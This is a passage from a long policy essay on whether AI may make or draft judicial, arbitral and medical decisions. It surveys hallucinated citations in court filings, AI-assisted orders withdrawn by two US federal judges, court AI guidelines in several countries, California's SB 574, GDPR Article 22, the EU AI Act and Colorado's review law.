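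- The law confers judicial power on people, such as judges, and on nobody else.
- A court owes the parties a hearing and reasons, and both must come from someone who answers for the result.
- Software holds no office and cannot answer for a result.
- Software therefore may not give the final ruling, even if it would rule more accurately than a judge.

The claim about judicial power is largely right as a description of current law. The United States Constitution lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", which would make little sense for a computer program. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the 46-country Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), also reserves judicial power to judges and limits AI to preparatory work. But the people who wrote constitutions had only human candidates to choose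 from, and a country can amend its constitution. Some judgments already take effect without a judge. In US federal courts, a clerk can enter judgment for a fixed sum when the defendant never responds. Existing law therefore gives little reason to keep judicial power with humans in the future.

CEPEJ gives one reason that would still apply if the law changed and the models improved. It argues that only people should decide whether a law complies with the constitution, because the answer affects how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. But few cases raise that question, and ordinary disputes, such as one over a stained carpet, do not.

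The claim about judicial power is weaker still for arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom people can choose instead of a court. An arbitrator's power usually comes from a contract in which the parties agree to accept the result. If two builders agree to let software settle their dispute, it isn't obvious whose authority the software has taken. Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association, accepts this distinction between arbitration and courts. Her organization offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes her as saying, "Courts will always and should always have humans in the loop."

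A hearing gives a party the chance to change the decision-maker's mind. Software can partly provide this, since different arguments produce different output and a model can read 900 pages without getting tired. The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, thinks more is necessary. Its AI policy of April 2026, which TaxGuru reproduces, describes justice as the work of accountable human beings "driven by conscience and values". Presumably the court means that a party should be able to plead with someone who understands what losing would mean to them. This is hard to test, and courts often don't offer that chance in person, because judges decide many motions on written submissions alone.

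The requirement of reasons is a bigger obstacle, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. CEPEJ recommends that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. No large language model available today does this reliably, so a court that took the recommendation literally could not use any of the chatbots discussed in the rest of the guidelines. Human reasons have a similar fault, since a judge may reach a result by instinct and find the arguments afterwards. American juries usually give no reasons at all. But when a judge publishes her reasons, lawyers will quote them to her in later cases, and she must either follow them or explain why she will not. A model's reasons in one case do not constrain its later rulings in this way unless someone designs the system so that they do.

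Judges are also less answerable than the argument suggests. In the United States, a losing party cannot sue a judge for damages over a wrong ruling, and a federal judge keeps her post for life unless Congress removes her. An appeal court can reverse her ruling, but it could also reverse one made by a machine. Compensation does not depend on a human judge either, since CEPEJ recommends that the state pay for any harm that AI causes in its courts. A human judge still offers a fairly modest kind of accountability that software cannot provide, because a named person has to explain the ruling in public and can face discipline if she behaved improperly in reaching it.

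Even if every premise holds, the argument supports a right to a human judge more clearly than a ban on automated rulings. Suppose a model decided small deposit claims, and either side could tick a box to have a judge decide the case afresh. Anyone who wanted a hearing and reasons from a person could then get them. In its guidelines, CEPEJ guarantees access to a human judge and also tells courts not to automate judicial decisions completely. This second rule makes sense if people would often fail to use their right to a judge, and many might. A tenant who finds the order convincing may never realize that the model misread her lease.

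### Speed and consistency

One objection is that legitimacy also depends on how promptly and consistently a court rules. If a landlord waits fourteen months for a hearing, and another landlord with the same lease gets the opposite result from a different judge, neither has much reason to respect the system. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls (the senior civil judge in England and Wales), argued in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI would speed up judicial work and let courts deliver justice at "more proportionate cost". He also expects the public to accept AI-made decisions in time, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). If he is right, and if legitimacy depends only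 on public acceptance, the case for human judges could eventually fail.

Defenders of human judges can reply that courts may gain speed by using AI to prepare cases while a judge still decides them. CEPEJ takes this position. It expects generative AI to measurably improve response times and consistency, and recommends that courts remain able to return to their old systems if it does not. But if the judge must read the whole file anyway, a model that summarizes it saves her much less time than one that decides the case.

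The argument that AI would make decisions more consistent is weaker. A model repeats its mistake in every similar case, whereas disagreement between judges gives an appeal court the chance to notice the question and settle it. Courts can also gain some consistency while still making the decisions themselves, for example by using a model to flag draft rulings that are out of line with earlier ones. Even if most of the public trusts the software, a right to a human judge is most useful to the people who do not.

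The weight speed deserves probably depends on what the parties stand to lose. When two people disagree over $900, a long delay may harm them more than an occasional wrong answer would. But few people would accept a machine's ruling to save a few months when the state wants to imprison someone. Similarly, CEPEJ suggests testing generative AI on payment orders, small money claims and standard fines in which all the evidence is on paper, and it requires full human judicial intervention where a case involves children, fundamental rights or detention. Even in the small claims, a judge must approve every output.

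Researchers have begun to compare models' rulings with those of judges. Even if a model did better than judges in every comparison, that would answer only the objection that models make errors, not the argument from legitimacy. The objection about errors has done more to bring about new rules.

### Invented cases

Discussions of this issue usually start with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. When the airline tried to have his claim dismissed, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. His signature should have meant that someone had made sure the filing was accurate, but he had not read any of the cases. The airline's lawyers could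 not find the invented ones. When the judge demanded copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, has collected rulings of this kind from around the world. As eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) explains, the database covers decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, usually fake citations, or where someone at least suspects that it did. The total has risen quickly:

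| Date | Decisions in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Law |
| July 2026 | 1,641 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 come from the United States. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the first 712 dated from 2025. That is slightly under two a day for that year. The database has grown by about five decisions a day in 2026, though some may be older ones that Charlotin found late.

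These numbers cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involved AI. They also leave out every fake that both the court and the other side missed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely. The database also includes filings by people who represented themselves, which a rule for lawyers would not cover.

Some errors come from uses that seem harmless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a California lawyer's brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The lawyer told the court that he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without reading the result.

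Better tools should reduce this problem, though they have not removed it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2024 tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Current products may do better. Software can also check whether a cited case exists, which would have caught every invented case in *Mata* but would not catch a misreading of a real one.

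### The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew

Judges have issued flawed AI-assisted work too. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases and attributed quotes to others that did not contain them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted language that was not in the law.

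The public learned the cause in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to both judges. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had released a draft by mistake. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help put together a draft from material on the public docket. An early version went onto the docket before the usual review.

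If these accounts are right, the errors got through because the drafts became rulings before anyone had finished reviewing them. Neals already prohibited his staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told them so only orally, and the prohibition was no safeguard against mistakes by an intern who ignored it. He has since put the policy in writing. Wingate's chambers already had several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but a draft could be issued without going through them. He now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

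Both accounts come from the judges themselves, and releasing a draft by mistake is less embarrassing than having read and approved the opinion. Either way, the orders are worse than a fake citation in a lawyer's brief, because an opponent can challenge a brief before it affects anyone, whereas Wingate's order suspended a state law. The parties received a ruling that carried a judge's name without a judge's finished reasoning. A person did eventually have to account for each order, as the legitimacy argument requires, but only after a senator wrote to ask for an explanation.

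On 31 July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It leaves individual courts to set their own policies.

### Rules for judges outside the United States

CEPEJ's guidelines are advice to governments and courts, and are based mostly on concerns about legitimacy. Under them, a model's output never binds a judge, who may opt out of receiving AI suggestions and need not justify departing from one. A judge who had to explain every disagreement would soon find it easier to agree. CEPEJ also advises against designing court AI to be as persuasive as possible, and gives the parties a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted.

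Still, CEPEJ would let AI come quite close to making the decision. It proposes that courts introduce generative AI in phases, beginning with administrative work. In the last phase, a model could propose drafts that include the relevant case law in highly standardized cases, for a judge to analyse and approve. Elsewhere in its guidelines, CEPEJ tells courts not to delegate legal reasoning, but applying case law in a draft seems to require some. Most courts are far from this last phase. In an October 2025 CEPEJ survey, 46% of 33 respondents reported that courts used generative AI, mainly for summaries and editing, and none mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of cases.

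The Gujarat High Court's policy is stricter. It forbids anyone to use AI to write a judgment or final order "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", whereas most of the medical rules in the United States accept AI assistance if a professional reviews it. The policy also prohibits using AI to sort evidence or summarize testimony. This follows from the idea that humans should weigh evidence, since summarizing testimony involves choosing what matters.

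The rest of the policy is less consistent. It lets a judge use AI to find precedents, extract their legal principles, outline a judgment and improve its language, as long as the legal analysis remains her own. But it also prohibits using AI "directly or indirectly" for any aspect of judicial reasoning or the application of law, and says these prohibitions override everything else. A cautious judge could conclude that she may not ask a model for an outline. According to LiveLaw, Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal has said that the court did not intend to ban AI and wanted to keep public trust from eroding.

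The policy covers judges and court staff, but other officials in Gujarat also decide legal disputes. In August 2026 the same court dealt with a state tax officer who admitted using AI to draft an order that relied on non-existent judgments. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that the court directed tax authorities to follow new instructions on AI and warned that violations would be contempt of court. India may also get national rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft the court published for comment, lists "human primacy" as its first principle.

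China's Supreme People's Court stated the legitimacy principle plainly in a December 2022 opinion, which bars AI from deciding a case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference, they remain responsible for the ruling, and they can stop using AI at any time. The opinion came days after ChatGPT's release, so the court probably had older tools in mind. The same document encourages courts to use AI widely, including software that warns court managers when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. A Chinese judge can therefore still formally disagree with the software, but may attract attention each time she does. CEPEJ's guidelines are meant to protect judges from this kind of pressure.

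The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It also requires them always to read the underlying documents, which goes further than most review rules because they cannot rely on a summary. The guidance accepts AI for summarizing text and for administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. A model may be useful for recalling law that a judge would recognize as correct, but it is a poor way to find law she cannot verify.

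Sir Colin Birss, who is to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, used ChatGPT in this way in 2023 to write part of a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. Requiring a judge to know the answer already is a sensible safety test, but it limits the tool to the tasks where judges need it least.

In October 2026 Birss, as lead judge for AI, set out a broader policy in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), under which AI is to support judicial decisions without replacing them. Legal Cheek reports that the policy bars AI from determining the outcome of a case and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. English judges do not generally have to tell the parties about their research or preparation, and the 2025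 guidance extends this to their use of AI. This differs from the position of CEPEJ, a body of the Council of Europe, to which the United Kingdom belongs. A party who does not know that a model helped to write a judgment can still appeal against errors in it, but is less likely to look for the kind that models make.

### California's rules for judges

California's Judicial Council adopted a binding rule and a set of recommendations on generative AI in 2025. Rule 10.430 requires state courts to set policies on how judges and court staff use generative AI, as Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* explains. A court that prohibits generative AI altogether doesn't need a policy. The rule applies to judges only in work other than deciding cases, such as running the court. The recommendations, in Standard 10.80, cover judges' use of generative AI in deciding cases.

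According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, under the standard, judges should keep confidential information out of public AI systems, avoid unlawful discrimination, take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors in it, remove biased or offensive content, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI in content that goes to the public. These are recommendations, so a judge who ignores them has not broken a rule, though the code of judicial ethics still applies.

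Nearly all of these recommendations are about the quality of the output, and none tells the judge to reach her own decision before reading the model's. A Los Angeles judge testing Learned Hand could read a tentative ruling the software drafted, confirm that the citations are real, and adopt it. She would have followed the standard's advice on accuracy, but the standard does not address how much of the case she must think through to have judged it herself.

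### What SB 574 requires of lawyers

California's legislature addressed lawyers and arbitrators in SB 574, a bill by Senator Thomas Umberg that passed both houses with no votes against. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the same day as AB 1979. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) contains the text that became law.

A lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. The statute does not define the phrase, but it also regulates lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", so it must allow them to draft a motion with a model. A lawyer who let a chatbot advise her clients and never read the conversations would almost certainly have delegated her practice. It is less clear whether a lawyer has done so if she checks the citations in a generated motion but does not consider whether it makes the best argument. Her control over the motion is as limited as that of the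 physician who approves 50 renewals with one click.

A lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct any errors in the material she uses. A responsible lawyer must also have "personally verified" every citation in court papers, whatever its source, so a lawyer who copies a footnote from an old brief must check it too. An earlier version would have required her to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Under the final wording, she can perhaps confirm that a case exists and contains the quotation without reading the whole opinion, though LoDuca would have violated either version.

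Enforcement of the citation rule is fairly lenient. The legislature placed the rule in an existing law on court sanctions, which gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged filing. If she does so, the court cannot penalize her under that law, even if the judge found the fake citation. This encourages quick corrections, but the opponent or the court still has to find the fake. A court cannot fine a client for her lawyer's unverified citations.

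Lawyers must also disclose their use of generative AI "to the court for all documents submitted to the court". There is no exception for minor uses, so a lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph apparently has to disclose it. If most lawyers come to use AI for something, most filings will carry the same notice, and it will do little to help a judge decide which ones to check.

England is likely to take a narrower approach. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, issued its final report on AI in court documents in October 2026. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) explains that the council proposed no new disclosure rule for lawyers' written arguments, for which they are already responsible. Witnesses of fact would have to certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and experts would have to declare any use of AI that generated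 or influenced the substance of theirs. This narrower approach seems better because a judge can evaluate a legal argument regardless of who wrote it, but a witness statement has little value unless it gives the witness's own recollection.

### What SB 574 requires of arbitrators and judges

Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment on it.

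The words "any part" are hard to apply. Suppose an arbitrator has 400 invoices to read and has a model pick out the 30 that seem to be in dispute. If choosing the relevant evidence is part of deciding, she has broken the law. The June draft also prohibited handing over any task that could influence a decision, which would have covered what she did. The legislature removed that prohibition, but the practice may still be unlawful, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had treated the prohibitions as different ways of stating one principle. The American Arbitration Association opposed the June draft unless the legislature amended it, and warned that such safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation".

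The statute sets no specific penalty for an arbitrator who delegates. A losing party would probably have to ask a court to set aside the award on an existing ground, such as the arbitrator exceeding her powers.

SB 574 does not bar judges from using AI or from adopting what it drafts. It orders the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80 in public and revise it as necessary, and sets no deadline. Many summaries describe earlier drafts, and the differences are large:

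| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' disclosure of AI use | Consider it for content provided to the public | Mandatory for all documents submitted to the court |
| Judges' disclosure of AI use | Mandatory if anyone relied on it in research or drafting | No duty in the statute |
| Judicial Council | No role | Must revisit Standard 10.80 |
| Arbitrator's responsibility for the award | Express duty to assume it, whatever AI she used | No express duty, but existing duties of neutrality and competence remain |

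In effect, the legislature moved the duty to disclose AI use from judges to lawyers, so two earlier sources are out of date. The committee's July analysis indicates that judges had to disclose their use of AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026), from January, indicates that lawyers did not necessarily have to. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the final text and is marked as verified on 2 October, still includes the arbitrator's duty to take full responsibility for the award.

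An arbitrator in California may not delegate any part of her decision, while a judge has only recommendations to follow. This is nearly the reverse of what the legitimacy argument supports. That argument is strongest for judges, who exercise public power over people who may not have agreed to it, and weakest for arbitrators, whom the parties usually choose.

Legislators may treat judges and arbitrators differently because they prefer to let the courts, as a separate branch of government, regulate how judges work. Arbitrators' errors are also harder to correct, because California courts generally will not overturn an award for a mistake of fact or law, whereas a party can appeal a judge's error. But a party who suspects that software wrote the judge's ruling against her will find it hard to raise this on appeal, because neither SB 574 nor Standard 10.80 requires the judge to tell her.

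## General rights to human review of automated decisions

The statutes in California and Illinois apply to particular professions. Other laws protect people affected by automated decisions in many sectors, so one rule can cover a refused loan, a rejected job application and a prescription renewal. Most of these laws allow automated decisions on conditions, and few ban them outright. Several give the affected person a right to have a human review the result afterwards, and some let that person agree in advance to an automated decision. Licensing law generally offers no such choice, because a patient's consent does not make it lawful to practise medicine without a licence.

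### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known general rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to return $900 of a deposit has legal effects. A prescription renewal probably has a similarly significant effect, since European data protection authorities cite access to health services as an example.

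The wording suggests that a person must object before the right protects her. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so an organization can break the rule even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- The organization needs the automated decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
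- The person has given explicit consent.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Health data have extra protection. An automated decision may be based on them only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

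Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement counted, a company could avoid the article by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. In guidance from 2018, the data protection authorities said that the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

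This test is stricter than California's. The clinic whose physician approves 50 renewals with one click probably complies with AB 1979, because she could still use her judgment. A European regulator who followed the guidance would ask whether she did use it. Since she opened no records, the regulator could treat all 50 renewals as solely automated, and the clinic would then need each patient's explicit consent or a law authorizing the practice.

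### When a recommendation is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed negative information about a loan applicant to a lender, which refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

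The German court that referred the case (C-634/21) had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would escape Article 22 because the lender made the final choice, and the lender usually could not explain a calculation it had not made.

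The same reasoning applies fairly well to a model's draft. Suppose an outside company's model reads the files in deposit disputes and drafts the orders, a clerk forwards them, and the judge signs almost all of them unchanged. The company is in much the same position as SCHUFA. Its draft leaves the judge less to do than a score leaves a lender, because the draft already contains the result and the reasons. The same problem arises when a doctor routinely adopts prescription renewals drafted by a vendor's chatbot.

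The comparison is limited because *SCHUFA* concerned credit scores and contracts, and the Court was worried that neither of two organizations would be held responsible. A hospital that runs its own software is responsible for both the draft and the approval, so a patient doesn't need the *SCHUFA* argument and can argue directly that the doctor's approval was a token gesture.

The Court also did not define how much reliance counts as strong. A high rate of agreement with the software, such as the one in Utah's pilot, would not prove strong reliance, because a doctor who works through every case and finds the software right will agree with it as often as one who never checks. A court would need other evidence, such as how long the doctor spent, whether she opened the record, and what she did with the drafts that were wrong.

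People subject to these decisions may ask how the organization reached them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the organization actually applied. A credit agency can meet this requirement by describing the factors it used and how they affected the score. An organization that uses a language model will find this harder because it cannot safely rely on the model's stated reasons.

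### How the AI Act classifies medical and court software

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It regulates AI software, the companies that supply it ("providers") and the organizations that use it ("deployers"). Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. A provider may sell such a system but must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and design it for human oversight.

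Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), medical software is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The EU's medical device rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that renews prescriptions would therefore almost certainly be high-risk, as would many programs that only advise a doctor, but a program that only types up a doctor's notes usually would not be.

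The high-risk rules cover court software through an annex of sensitive uses. The annex includes helping a judge to research and interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to the facts, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. The European Commission considers tools for lawyers to be outside the annex because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. On that view, the high-risk rules do not cover software that invents cases for a lawyer's brief, but they could cover a judge's research tool that makes the same mistake.

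Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act. The European Commission explains that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which human involvement cannot alter. If a doctor really decides each case, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but her software remains high-risk under the AI Act, which requires human oversight among other duties.

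### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in the annex if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or does preparatory work. The exemption does not cover medical devices that are high-risk under product law, or any system that profiles people. Providers assess whether their own systems qualify, and national authorities supervise them.

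A provider could describe almost any draft as preparation for the judge's decision, so a generous reading of "preparatory" would leave little of the rule. The European Commission reads it narrowly. A tool may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but one that recommends a result or evaluates the particular case is no longer doing preparatory work. The draft guidelines apply this to many kinds of court software:

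| What the tool does for a judge | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
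| Checks a judge's draft for factual points it does not address | Exempt |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside the listed use |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the listed use |

On this reading, the model that drafts the $900 deposit order is clearly high-risk. Learned Hand, the tool being tested in Los Angeles, would also be high-risk if a European court used it to draft tentative rulings.

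The Commission is less convincing on timelines. It holds that a tool that builds them organizes the evidence without evaluating it, but the tool has to select which events to include. Leaving out the photograph of the stained carpet can affect the result as much as a bad draft would.

Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into modules that look harmless, because the European Commission would assess the combination. If a company presents its general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them.

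A court that turns a general chatbot into a tool for drafting orders may take on a provider's duties and might then struggle to carry them out. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, note that whoever builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for compliance but may lack the technical information to prove it.

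The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

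Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarizes the five abilities that the article requires of an overseer:

- Knowing what the system can do and where it fails.
- Watching for automation bias in her own decisions.
- Reading the output correctly.
- Setting the output aside or reversing it.
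- Shutting the system down.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. A hospital could not meet this requirement by assigning a receptionist, or a junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the software.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes Article 14 as a standard of capability. Bauer argues that a regulator can see whether a deployer has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. AB 1979 has a similar weakness. Experiments can test whether people are able to stay alert to automation bias at all.

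The EU's legislators wrote human confirmation of individual results into the AI Act where they wanted it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for medicine or courts. A clinic could arguably comply with Article 14 by having a doctor monitor the chatbot and stop it when something goes wrong, an arrangement called a human on the loop. Under the Act's preamble, the final decision in court cases "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides how courts interpret a law and does not create a duty by itself.

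Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems listed in the annex a right to an explanation from the deployer. This would help the landlord who lost part of his case, but not the patient, because her chatbot is high-risk under product law rather than the annex.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, so they will not move again merely because the standards are late.

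Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the European Commission. A court that buys a drafting tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR and the medical device rules apply in the meantime.

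### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically even if none of the three European exceptions applies. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

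The older restriction still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, including health data. An organization can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. British patients therefore keep most of the protection they had before.

The new provisions, much like the European guidance, define a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, and could use this power either to rule out one-click approval or to declare it sufficient.

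Whether a decision uses sensitive data is an imperfect guide to how much a person stands to lose. An automated eviction order could come under the looser rule if the family's file contained no sensitive data, such as details of their health or religion. A dispute over a small deposit would come under the stricter rule if the model relied on a doctor's letter about the tenant's asthma.

### Colorado's right to reconsideration

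Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, that the US Department of Justice supported the suit, and that a federal court halted enforcement. The governor had wanted changes since he signed the original, and a working group he convened had already proposed a narrower bill.

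He signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date, and the National Law Review warns that the rules may arrive shortly before then.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". A judge who signed a draft order without looking at the photographs would fail this test. The definition does not mention time,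 though a reviewer with only a few seconds could hardly consider the evidence.

The right to this review is much weaker than the definition suggests. A person must ask for review after an adverse outcome, and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. A company with millions of users and a cheap product might argue that it cannot afford reviewers. The affected person cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must normally give the company 60 days to correct a violation first.

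Colorado's law covers decisions about health care, insurance, housing, jobs, loans, education and essential government services, if software materially influences them. But it exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and most decisions by organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms are also largely exempt. Colorado deals with much of medicine through statutes on insurers and therapists instead.

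### The two cases under each law

Suppose a chatbot renews a blood-pressure prescription, or a model issues an order in a deposit dispute, and no person reviews either decision. The table assumes that each case arises where the law applies and that the high-risk duties and Colorado's law have taken effect.

| Law | Unreviewed prescription renewal | Unreviewed small-claims order |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed with explicit consent and a right to human intervention, or under a public-interest law with safeguards; otherwise forbidden | Forbidden unless a law authorizes it and provides safeguards |
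| EU AI Act | Allowed if the system and its oversight meet the high-risk rules | No express ban; the high-risk rules apply, and the preamble favours a human decision |
| UK 2025 Act | Allowed with explicit consent, or on public-interest grounds, and a right to challenge it | Allowed with a right to challenge it, unless the order relies on sensitive data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Usually not covered | Not covered |

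Stricter rules can still apply alongside these laws. A European country may reserve prescribing to doctors, and England's judicial policy requires a judge to review AI output even where data protection law would allow an automated decision.

The patient's main protection is the requirement that she consent. Her consent is valid only if she has a real choice, so a European clinic would probably have to offer her a doctor as an alternative to the chatbot. Her right to challenge the prescription renewal gives her little protection, because she may have no reason to object until the drug has harmed her.

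A court cannot rely on consent in the same way, because the landlord did not choose to be sued, so it would need a statute. Germany already has one that lets public authorities issue fully automated decisions where the law permits it and the official would have no discretion. A dispute about how much a carpet stain is worth would not easily fit that model. If a European court issued automated orders without such a law, the landlord would have to raise the problem on appeal, because data protection authorities do not supervise courts acting judicially.

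Colorado's law does not apply to the deposit order, because it regulates people doing business in the state and does not list court judgments among the decisions it covers. It also exempts most clinics in the state. The exemption applies only to health-care providers operating from a location in Colorado, so an out-of-state company that used a chatbot to renew Coloradans' prescriptions might be covered if the FDA did not oversee its software. A patient could then ask for human review if the chatbot denied her a renewal, but not if it renewed a drug she should have stopped taking.

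## The case for letting AI act without a human checking each decision

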